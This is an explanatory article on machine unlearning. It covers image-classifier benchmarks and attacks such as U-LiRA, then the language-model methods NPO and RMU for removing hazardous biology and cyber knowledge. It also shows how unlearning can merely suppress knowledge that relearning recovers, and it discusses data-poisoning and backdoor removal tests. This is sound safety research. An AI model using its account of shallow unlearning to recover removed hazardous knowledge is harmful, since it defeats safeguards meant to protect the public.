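# What image-classifier unlearning benchmarks teach about removing hazardous knowledge from language models

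## What does unlearning mean for an image classifier and for a language model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and for several years the main reason to care about it was privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. Retraining the model without the data is sure to remove those traces, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for changes to a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) that require less computation and have nearly the same effect.

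Most unlearning methods and benchmarks were developed on small image classifiers. In about 2022, researchers began applying related methods to language models, at first to remove private and copyrighted text. They soon also tried to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Whether the image work is useful for removing hazardous knowledge depends first on what forgetting means in each setting.

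### Five hundred airplanes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare 18 unlearning methods. The training set has 50,000 of the pictures, including 5,000 of airplanes. Suppose a photographer withdraws permission for 500 of the airplane pictures. Those 500 are the forget set, and the other 49,500 training pictures are the retain set. The classifier trained on all 50,000 is the original model, and a second classifier trained from scratch on only the retain set is the retrained reference. Unlearning alters the original model, and it succeeds to the extent that the altered model resembles the retrained reference.

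The retrained reference has never seen the 500 pictures, but it has learned from 4,500 other airplanes, so it will still label most of the 500 correctly. If it recognizes 95% of unfamiliar airplanes (an invented figure), it will get about 95% of the forget set right. The original model, which has partly memorized those pictures, might score close to 100%. Good unlearning should therefore lower forget accuracy, the share of forget-set items the model gets right, by about five points. If the classifier labels all 500 airplanes as birds, unlearning has lowered forget accuracy too far, and the unusually low score is a trace of the deleted data.

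If the forget set is instead all 5,000 airplanes, the retrained reference has no airplane class, so the right forget accuracy is zero. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues tested both cases in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which they called selective and class unlearning. They also argued that the target depends on the purpose. Error on the forget set should be as high as possible when removing a harmful bias or an outdated label, but only as high as the retrained reference's when protecting a user's privacy.

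There is a formal version of the privacy target. Training involves random choices, so a training procedure $A$ applied to data $D$ yields a distribution over possible models, written $A(D)$. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, call an unlearning procedure $R$ exact if, for every forget set $D_f$ and corresponding retain set $D_r$,

$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D_r).$$

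Nobody inspecting the resulting weights could then tell whether they came from unlearning or retraining. A useless model can still meet the definition. Liu and colleagues note that a training procedure that always returns the same constant model satisfies it trivially. Approximate unlearning requires only a near-match instead of equality. Nearly all the methods below are approximate, and most come with no guarantee.

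The retrained reference is also an imperfect standard, and Kurmanji and colleagues recount two objections to it. Thudi and colleagues showed that training on two datasets with no overlap can produce almost identical weights, so matching the reference's weights does not prove that the data's influence has gone. Goel and colleagues pointed out that retraining with slightly different settings gives a different model, so a model may have unlearned successfully even if it doesn't match one particular reference. In practice, researchers mostly compare the models' behavior rather than their weights.

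### Hazardous biology

A language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer might want it to lose the biology that would help someone build a weapon but keep the biology that a student or a brewer needs. Nobody can point to 500 items that contain the hazardous knowledge, because it is scattered over textbooks, papers and forum posts, and much of it is hard to separate from ordinary science.

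Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used text to represent the knowledge to be removed. For biology, their forget set was research papers related to their test, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Their retain set was Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They deliberately withheld the test questions from the unlearning method because they wanted it to generalize from a sample to a whole field. Forget accuracy here is the share of questions about the targeted knowledge that the model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

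Language models lack a retrained reference. To build one, someone would have to find and remove every relevant passage among trillions of tokens, then pay for the training run again. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using a small set of invented facts. They had GPT-4 create 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a language model on all of them. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. Since the facts occur nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors is a proper reference, and producing it takes little compute.

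TOFU falls between the two cases. Maini and colleagues describe it as entity-level forgetting, in which the model should lose everything about a person, and distinguish it from instance-level forgetting, which concerns the answer to a single question. Unlearning the 500 airplanes should remove what the model learned only from those pictures. Unlearning all 5,000 should also remove the category, whose boundaries are known because every picture is labeled. Hazardous biology is a body of knowledge with no such labels, and the forget set contains only a sample of it.

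### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can make a model stop giving an answer by suppressing information or by removing it. Suppressed information no longer shows in the outputs but stays in the weights. After removal, nobody can recover the information from the weights more easily than from those of the retrained reference. This difference is crucial for the photographer's privacy, and even more so for hazardous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download.

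An output-level test measures only a model's answers or probabilities. Forget accuracy is the clearest example, and it cannot by itself distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge.

Membership inference also uses the model's outputs, but to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. In the basic version, an attacker trains a small classifier on the model's losses, which measure how wrong its predictions are, because training examples tend to have low losses. After unlearning, the attacker tries to tell forget-set pictures from pictures the model never saw, and 50% accuracy means the attacker can't distinguish them. The attack detects too much forgetting as well as too little. When Kurmanji and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 classifier forget part of one class, the basic attack was right 65% of the time on the original model and 54% on the retrained reference.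 It was right 78% of the time on a model whose error on the forget set had risen too far.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) to see what they still encode. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of their questions to pick the right option out of four from the activations at each layer, and scored them on the other half.

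In a relearning test, the researcher briefly trains the unlearned model again and checks whether forgotten material returns faster or more fully than in the retrained reference. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) brought this test to unlearned language models. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues justify the test by arguing that low accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting if a small change to the weights brings the knowledge back, and they call such forgetting shallow.

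### The methods built for classifiers

All the classifier methods start from the original model's weights and train further. Here $\theta$ denotes the current weights, and $L_r(\theta)$ and $L_f(\theta)$ are the average losses on the retain set and the forget set. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

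Fine-tuning on the retain set is the simplest method. It minimizes $L_r(\theta)$ for a few more passes over the retained pictures and leaves out the forget set. The loss has no term for forgetting, so the method is meant to work by letting the model gradually forget examples it no longer trains on. If the model already fits the retain set well, the gradients of this loss are small and the model may hardly change.

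Gradient ascent uses the forget set alone. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way, which amounts to minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -L_f(\theta).$$

The rationale is that increasing the loss roughly reverses the descent by which the model learned those examples. But $L_f$ has no upper limit, so $L_{\text{GA}}$ has no minimum at which the procedure would naturally stop.

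For example, suppose a classifier decides whether a picture shows an airplane from two features: an airplane shape, which every airplane has, and a smudge, which occurs only in the single picture in the forget set. Its score $s$ is the sum of the weights of the features present, and the probability it gives is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The original weights are 3 for the shape and 1 for the smudge. A classifier trained without the smudged picture would have weights of, say, 3 and 0. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient ascent subtracts $1-p$ from both weights, where $p$ is the current probability for the smudged picture.

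| Steps of ascent | Shape weight | Smudge weight | Probability "airplane", smudged picture | Probability "airplane", other airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 18 | 2.51 | 0.51 | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| 31 | 0.71 | −1.29 | 36.1% | 67.1% |
| 33 | −0.79 | −2.79 | 2.7% | 31.2% |
| 43 | −10.76 | −12.76 | below 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Retrained reference | 3.00 | 0.00 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

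The first two dozen steps of gradient ascent change little, because $1-p$ is small while the model is confident. The steps then grow as its confidence falls. By step 33 the picture is effectively forgotten, but the steps are now at their largest, and each one subtracts nearly a full unit from the shape weight. Ten steps later, the classifier cannot recognize any airplane.

In the row for step 18, the model's output on the smudged picture is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the retrained reference's, so the model would pass an output-level test on that picture. But half of the smudge weight is still in place. The outputs match because ascent also weakened the shape weight, which makes this a small example of suppression.

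Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved for simple classifiers that the gradient keeps a constant size on an example the model has already unlearned, so the weights drift away from the original in proportion to the number of steps. They called this catastrophic collapse and saw it in a language model on TOFU too. When the model was made to forget 1% of the authors, its resemblance to the retrained reference peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply, and in longer runs it ended up producing gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

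NegGrad+ adds the obvious protection. It descends on the retain set while it ascends on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{NegGrad+}}(\theta) = \lambda L_r(\theta) - L_f(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed it as a stronger version of plain ascent, which they call NegGrad, and tuned the balance with care. The tuning matters because the second term is as unbounded as before. In the two-weight example, once the smudged picture's probability is near zero, the two pushes on the shape weight cancel only when the other airplanes' probability equals $1 - 1/\lambda$. Keeping it at 95% takes $\lambda = 20$. With $\lambda = 1$ the other airplanes sink toward zero as well, only more slowly. Meanwhile the smudge weight falls forever, so the deleted picture stands out more and more from pictures the model never saw.

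Random relabeling avoids the runaway by giving the model a definite target. Graves and colleagues (2021) assigned random labels to the forget set and trained for a few updates. The variant that Cadet and colleagues tested draws new labels at every pass while also training on the retain set with its true labels. With ten classes and labels that keep changing, the best the model can do on a forget-set picture is to give every class a probability of 10%, which gives a minimum loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Uniform predictions are wrong for the 500 airplanes, though, because the retrained reference would confidently classify most of them as airplanes.

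SCRUB is the most elaborate of the five. Kurmanji and colleagues treat the original model as a frozen teacher, and train a copy of it, the student, to match the teacher on the retain set and to diverge from it on the forget set. Let $d(x;\theta)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities for a picture $x$, a measure that is zero when they agree. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SCRUB}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\underset{x \in D_r}{\text{mean}}\; d(x;\theta) \;+\; \gamma\, L_r(\theta) \;-\; \underset{x \in D_f}{\text{mean}}\; d(x;\theta),$$

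with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as adjustable weights. When they minimized all of it at once, the loss oscillated, because the terms pull against each other. So SCRUB alternates: one pass over the forget set to push the student away, one pass over the retain set to pull it back, and some extra retain passes at the end to repair damage.

SCRUB's divergence term has no upper limit either, and the 78% in the membership test above was the attack's accuracy against SCRUB. To correct for this, SCRUB can rewind to an earlier version of the model, using copies saved after each pass of training. At the end of training, it measures the error on held-out pictures of the same kind as the forget set (other airplanes, in the running case) and returns to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy from 78% to 59%. It requires held-out examples that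 resemble the forget set in everything except membership in the training data. Such examples are easy to find for airplanes, but it is less clear what they would be for a body of knowledge.

### What passed into language models

A language model answers with a string of tokens rather than a single label, but the same kind of training loss applies. Maini and colleagues average $-\log p$ over the tokens of the correct answer, given the question. $L_f$ and $L_r$ keep their meaning when this loss replaces the classifier's. They say they borrowed their baselines from computer vision and from work on tabular data because unlearning for language was so new.

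Gradient ascent came across unchanged. NegGrad+ has a twin called gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues credit to Liu, Liu and Stone:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = L_r(\theta) - L_f(\theta).$$

That is NegGrad+ with $\lambda = 1$. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for each forget example to keep compute proportional to the size of the forget set, so unlearning uses only a fraction of the retain set. Liu and colleagues are credited with the method, but they warned that merely lowering performance on deleted data does not protect privacy, and their own proposal achieved exact unlearning by storing extra models.

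A baseline called KL minimization uses the retain half of SCRUB. It performs gradient ascent on the loss for the forget set and keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. In a counterpart to random relabeling, Maini and colleagues replace each forget-set answer with one of a hundred versions of "I don't know" and train on these along with the true answers for the retain set. Random relabeling and its counterpart both give the model a harmless target to learn, but they teach it a response that the retrained reference would not give, since a model that had never heard of an invented author might well make something up.

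Among these works, only Li and colleagues applied SCRUB to a language model. They ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model as a comparison and found that it badly hurt the model's ability to hold a conversation. Fine-tuning on the retain set is now mostly used as the retain term in other methods' losses, rather than alone. NPO and RMU, the two methods that most influenced later work on language models, both date from 2024 and were designed for language models from the start.

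### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a brake on gradient ascent. It comes from direct preference optimization, a way to train chat models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, and drop the missing half of the formula. With $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $\pi_o(y \mid x)$ for the original model's, the loss is

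$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \underset{(x,y)\in D_f}{\text{mean}}\; \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_o(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The logarithm of one plus a positive number cannot fall below zero, so the loss has a floor. More useful in practice is the effect on each step. The gradient is that of plain ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\,\beta} + \pi_o^{\,\beta}}.$$

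At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$. If $\beta = 1$ and the answer has become a hundred times less likely, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example barely changes the weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same drop leaves $W$ at 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

In the airplane example, if we switch from plain ascent to NPO with $\beta = 1$ at step 33, the probability for the other airplanes falls from 31% to 24% over the next ten steps, whereas plain ascent took it to 0.002%. Zhang and colleagues proved a matching result for logistic regression, assuming that the forget-set examples are few and nearly unrelated to one another. They showed that the distance from the original weights grows with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The weights still keep drifting under NPO because the loss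 continues to fall, however slightly, until the answer's probability is zero, and the formula doesn't include the retrained reference's probability.

NPO does not specify a replacement answer, which *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) lists as a difference between NPO and its parent method. It also does not protect anything outside the forget set, so Zhang and colleagues add the retain loss $L_r$. They were surprised to find that a moderate weight on this loss also improved forgetting as measured by TOFU. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. Because the NPO loss depends only on the probability of particular answer strings, it does not constrain the model's internal activations or how the model responds when someone asks for the same fact in other words.

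NPO may also forget less of the targeted data, because its updates weaken sooner than those of gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared how strongly the two methods act on that data and found gradient ascent the stronger. The earlier weakening is also part of the reason NPO does less damage to the rest of the model.

### Representation misdirection

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the answers alone and works on the model's interior. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. Li and colleagues pick one fairly early layer. On forget text they push its activations toward a fixed random direction, and on retain text they hold them where the original model had them. Let $h_\theta(t)$ and $h_o(t)$ be the activations at that layer for token $t$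 in the current and in the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \underset{t \in D_f}{\text{mean}}\; \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\; \underset{t \in D_r}{\text{mean}}\; \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_o(t) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length one, drawn at random before training and then kept fixed. Its entries are random numbers between 0 and 1 before scaling, so it is random only among directions with no negative component. The number $c$ says how far to push, and $\alpha$ how firmly to hold the retain text in place. The procedure runs in four steps:

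1. Feed a piece of forget text to the model and measure how far its activations lie from $c\,u$.
2. Feed a piece of retain text to the current and the original model, and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to shrink the weighted sum.
4. Repeat, alternating between biology and cybersecurity text if both have to go.

Both terms are squared distances, so the loss cannot diverge as it does in gradient ascent. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as making activations "scrambled" on hazardous data while leaving them unchanged on the rest. The later layers then receive input unlike anything in their training. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) predicts that if the activations on forget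 text equal $c\,u$ plus a little noise, the scores for the next token become partly random, the model loses confidence, and it produces wrong or meaningless text.

They also found that RMU fails when the activations at the chosen layer are already larger than $c$, because the forget loss does not converge. This makes the method weak in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets $c$ according to the size of the activations.

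RMU constrains activations at a single layer, on two collections of text. It updates only that layer and the two below it, so whatever the other layers encode about biology stays as it was. Li and colleagues note that, because it changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The loss also places no constraint on text that belongs to neither collection. The retain set, Wikitext, contains little specialist virology, so the retain term hardly protects harmless virology, and the model's scores on general virology and computer security questions dropped sharply while college biology held up. Li and colleagues had also collected biology and security texts for the retain set, but they left them out because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set and so did not reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

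### Which methods are still in use

All of these methods are old by the standards of late 2026, and they remain in the literature mainly as baselines for newer methods.

| Method | Dates from | Effect on the forget set | Protection for the rest | Used or studied in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | before 2021 | none directly | trains on the retain set | image classifiers |
| Gradient ascent | before 2023 | raises the loss without limit | none | image classifiers and language models |
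| Random relabeling | 2021 | trains toward random labels | retain loss, in later versions | image classifiers, inside another method |
| Gradient difference | 2022 | raises the loss without limit | retain loss | language models |
| NegGrad+ | 2023 | raises the loss without limit | retain loss, tuned weight | image classifiers |
| SCRUB | 2023 | diverges from the original's outputs | matches outputs, plus retain loss | image classifiers |
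| NPO | 2024 | lowers the answer's probability, with a brake | none, unless with a retain loss | language models |
| RMU | 2024 | redirects activations at one layer | holds activations on retain text | language models |

For image classifiers, *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) examined SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SalUn, which uses random relabeling to update only the weights that matter most for the forget set. The *SoK* survey (May 2026) still compared gradient ascent and fine-tuning with full retraining on CIFAR-10.

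For language models, *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) used gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and NPO as baselines on all three of its tasks. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compared its method with gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, using Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than those TOFU originally used. Dang and colleagues (AAAI 2025) started from RMU.

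## How did weak tests make image classifiers seem to forget?

The classifier methods first looked effective on output-level tests, mainly forget accuracy and a simple form of membership inference. From 2022 on, researchers built harder tests and found that methods that had seemed close to retraining left many deleted pictures easy to identify. The harder tests also have flaws, and two critiques from 2025 question how much membership inference can show about forgetting.

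### Why low forget accuracy proves little

A classifier can score low on the forget set because it has forgotten those pictures or because it no longer works. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) tested four published methods for removing one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. Two of them, Amnesiac Unlearning and LCODEC, reduced forget accuracy from 98% to between 20% and 23%. But their error on test pictures was 74% and 80%, and random guessing among five classes would give 20% forget accuracy and 80% error. A third method, Fisher forgetting, left forget accuracy at about 95%, slightly higher than before, and took 14 times as long as retraining.

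A classifier that works well can also pass without having forgotten much. Goel and colleagues trained classifiers with 110 layers, then retrained only the last 1, 10 or 50 layers from scratch on the retain set. As more layers are retrained, a sensitive test's scores should move gradually toward those of the retrained reference model. When the forget set was a whole class, forget accuracy and membership test scores both matched the reference's after only the last layer was retrained. The last layer turns the features computed by earlier layers into class labels, so a new last layer trained without the label "airplane" will not predict it, whatever the other 109 layers still encode. When the forget set was a random sample from all classes, the test scores barely differed between retraining one layer and retraining ten.

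Comparing weights doesn't solve the problem either. Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost identical weights and test error but differ greatly in how easily small changes to the input fool them, or in how evenly their errors fall on different groups.

### One rule for all pictures, or one for each

The basic membership attack applies the same rule to every picture. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this a population attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. It is weak because some pictures are much easier to classify than others, whether or not the model has trained on them.

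Suppose an attacker examines two airplane pictures, an ordinary one and one taken from an odd angle. The attacker converts the probability $p$ that a model assigns to the correct label into a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and grows as the model becomes more confident. The table shows invented average logits, with probabilities in brackets.

| Picture | Models that never saw it | Models that trained on it and unlearned it |
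|---|---|---|
| Odd angle | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| Ordinary | 4 (98.2%) | 6 (99.8%) |

If the logits vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker with a separate cutoff for each picture (1 for the odd one and 5 for the ordinary one) is right 84% of the time. With one cutoff for both pictures, the best possible accuracy is about 67%, because the ordinary airplane gets a higher logit from models that never saw it than the odd one gets from models that trained on it. With many pictures of widely varying difficulty, a single cutoff does little better than guessing, even though the unlearning method leaks just as much information.

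### U-LiRA step by step

Hayes and colleagues built an attack that has a separate rule for each picture. They called it U-LiRA, after LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues had designed for ordinary membership inference. The attacker knows the training and unlearning procedures and has access to similar data. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack works as follows:

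1. Train many models on random datasets that include $x$, and apply the unlearning procedure to remove it. Train equally many models without $x$. These are called shadow models, and the attacker knows the history of each.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to $y$, and convert it to a logit. Probabilities bunch up near 100%, and the logit spreads them out: 99% and 99.9% are 2.3 apart as logits. It also brings their distribution closer to a bell curve.
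3. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve with a mean and a variance) to the logits from the models that unlearned $x$, and another to those from the models that never saw it. Call them $\mathcal{N}(\mu_f, \sigma_f^2)$ and $\mathcal{N}(\mu_u, \sigma_u^2)$.
4. Obtain the logit $s$ from the model under attack and compute the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_f, \sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}.$$

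If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the attacker guesses that the model trained on $x$ and unlearned it. If both histories were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this guess is right is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$. Suppose the model under attack gives the odd-angle airplane a logit of 1.8. Then $\Lambda$ is about 5, and the probability is about 83%. If unlearning were perfect, the two Gaussians would coincide, $\Lambda$ would always be 1, and the attacker could do no better than chance.

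U-LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test detects more true cases at the same rate of false alarms when both distributions are known. It only approximates this ideal, since it reduces each model to a single number and assumes that the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Ten thousand unlearned classifiers

To run the attack on CIFAR-10, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the training set. For each classifier, they drew 40 forget sets of 200 pictures from one class and unlearned each set separately, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half as shadow models and half as targets. Each of the 5,000 pictures in the class had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

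They compared U-LiRA with the population attack of Kurmanji and colleagues, the most accurate of the population attacks they tried. That attack also had the advantage of training on outputs of the model under attack, while U-LiRA had to learn from shadow models. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse (which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights toward zero), the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population attack is right 55% of the time, U-LiRA is right 60% to 65% of the time. A researcher who had only the population attack's result could reasonably conclude that the deleted pictures were nearly safe.

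So unlearning reduced the attack's accuracy, but by less than the usual test suggested. With every method, some of the forgotten pictures became easier to identify after unlearning.

Unlearning could also make retained pictures more exposed. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on pictures of the same class that nobody had asked to delete. Nearly 70% of them were more exposed after unlearning with NegGrad+, as were more than half with SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse. This is likely because these methods fine-tune on the retain set, so the model fits those pictures more closely. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce other people's privacy, and tests run only on the forget set don't detect this.

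Hayes and colleagues trace the failures on the forget set to the use of averages. SCRUB's rewinding, for instance, matches only the average error on the forget set. But pictures are unlearned at different speeds, so at any stopping point the model will have unlearned some too little and others too much. Chance also affects the result for a single picture. For one picture, the researchers made 100 models that had unlearned it and differed only in the random order of the training data. Across these models, the attack gave an average probability above 90% that the picture had been in the training set, but it guessed wrong on ten of them.

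### The same attack on PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, plus 300 that they wrote: 100 random strings of characters, 100 pieces of made-up private information such as salaries, and 100 false answers. After 15 passes, the model could complete all 300 correctly. They then tried to make it unlearn one group of 100 at a time, either by gradient ascent on that group or by fine-tuning on the rest. Because fine-tuning takes much less compute than full training, they could use 20 models that had trained on the 300 items and 20 that had not.

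The population attack again made unlearning look much more successful than U-LiRA did. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at or above about 80% throughout unlearning for the private information and the false answers, and dropped clearly lower only for the random strings. The strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, when their losses overlapped with those from models that had never seen them. With further passes, the losses separated again in the opposite direction, and U-LiRA's accuracy rose again.

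Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from the procedure once the model gave it a probability as low as a model that had never trained on it would. Many strings kept getting less likely anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

The PaLM 2 figures don't measure quite the same thing as the CIFAR-10 ones, because the comparison models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had also been through unlearning, though of other pictures, while those in the PaLM 2 experiment had not. An accuracy of 80% therefore shows that the unlearned model was easy to tell from a retrained reference on these items, but part of the difference may be damage from unlearning rather than leftover memory. The items were also specific sentences that the model had memorized shortly before, which is very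 different from a body of knowledge learned from millions of documents.

### Planting an effect and looking for it afterwards

Another way to build a harder test is to give the forget set a known effect on the model and check whether unlearning reverses it. In their interclass confusion test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some of the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 before training, so the original model learned to confuse the two animals. They then used the mislabeled pictures as the forget set and, after unlearning, counted how many cats the model still called dogs and vice versa. They counted these errors on the mislabeled pictures to measure memorization, and on unseen pictures to see whether the confusion had spread.

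The same partly retrained classifiers that had passed the class removal test now failed. When Goel and colleagues retrained only the last layer, most of the confusion remained, and it decreased gradually as they retrained more layers. No other test they tried separated the degrees of forgetting so consistently. Swapping labels between two similar classes was important because labels assigned at random left traces on the mislabeled pictures but had no clear effect on unseen ones. Mislabeling 1% of the dataset was enough to detect leftover memorization, and 5% was enough to detect the spread to unseen pictures.

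The test also avoids Goel and colleagues' objection to relying on one particular retrained reference, because any model trained only on the correctly labeled pictures should be free of the planted confusion, whatever its settings. But passing is necessary, not sufficient, because a method might undo the confusion between cats and dogs and still leave other traces of the same pictures.

A similar test uses data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered or mislabeled examples into the training data to make the model misbehave. Unlearning those examples should stop the misbehavior. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tried this on image and text models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They saw some signs that unlearning could help, but concluded that the methods were "not yet ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. They also called for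 a wider variety of evaluations for methods without provable guarantees.

*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that includes poisoned CIFAR-10 data, reports more mixed results, which varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. It covers flipped labels and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an answer the attacker chose. Against flipped labels, ℓ1-sparse best balanced removing the effect with keeping the model accurate, while another method, PGU, no longer preserved accuracy when the number of poisoned pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Both works assume that the developer has already found the poisoned examples, though finding them is often harder in practice than removing their effect.

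### The competition's score

In 2023, a public competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, applied the per-example approach on a large scale. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams took part. The classifier predicted a person's age group from a photo of their face. In the competition's scenario, some people ask for their photos to be deleted, and these photos, about 2% of the training data, are the forget set. Entries had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

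The score starts from a relaxed version of exact unlearning. As before, $A(D_r)$ is the retrained reference and $R(D, A(D), D_f)$ is the unlearned model, and both are random. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[R(D, A(D), D_f) \in T] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two models exchanged. Apart from a small allowance $\delta$, no outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ this is exact unlearning.

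Nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ directly for a neural network, but an attack can show that it must be large. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a model is unlearned or retrained. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that the attacker mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models mistaken for unlearned ones. The definition implies that

$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{FNR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

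so if $\varepsilon$ is small, both error rates cannot be small at once. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$ and both error rates are 0.1, then $\hat\varepsilon = \ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. Some outcomes are then at least nine times as likely under one procedure as under the other. If both error rates are 0.5, the attacker is guessing and $\hat\varepsilon = \ln 1 = 0$. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound. A successful attack therefore proves that unlearning was imperfect, but a failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because the attack may have been weak.

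The organizers therefore looked for a strong attack on each photo separately. They ran every entry 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained models. For each photo in the forget set, they recorded every model's logit for the correct label and tried many simple rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Some rules used a single cutoff, and others used two, to catch cases where one group's logits cluster tightly in the middle of the other's. For each photo, they used the rule that gave the highest $\hat\varepsilon$.

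Using cutoffs also avoids a weakness of U-LiRA, which assumes that logits follow a Gaussian distribution. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the logits had two separate peaks. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for a version without that assumption. An unlearning method could therefore do better against U-LiRA by producing logits that aren't Gaussian, without forgetting any more.

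The competition's score converts each photo's $\hat\varepsilon$ into points, which halve with every additional 0.5. A photo with an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 2.2 has passed four such steps, so it earns a sixteenth of the points of a well-forgotten photo. The average over the forget set is the forgetting score $\mathcal{F}$. Two utility factors then penalize damage to the rest of the model:

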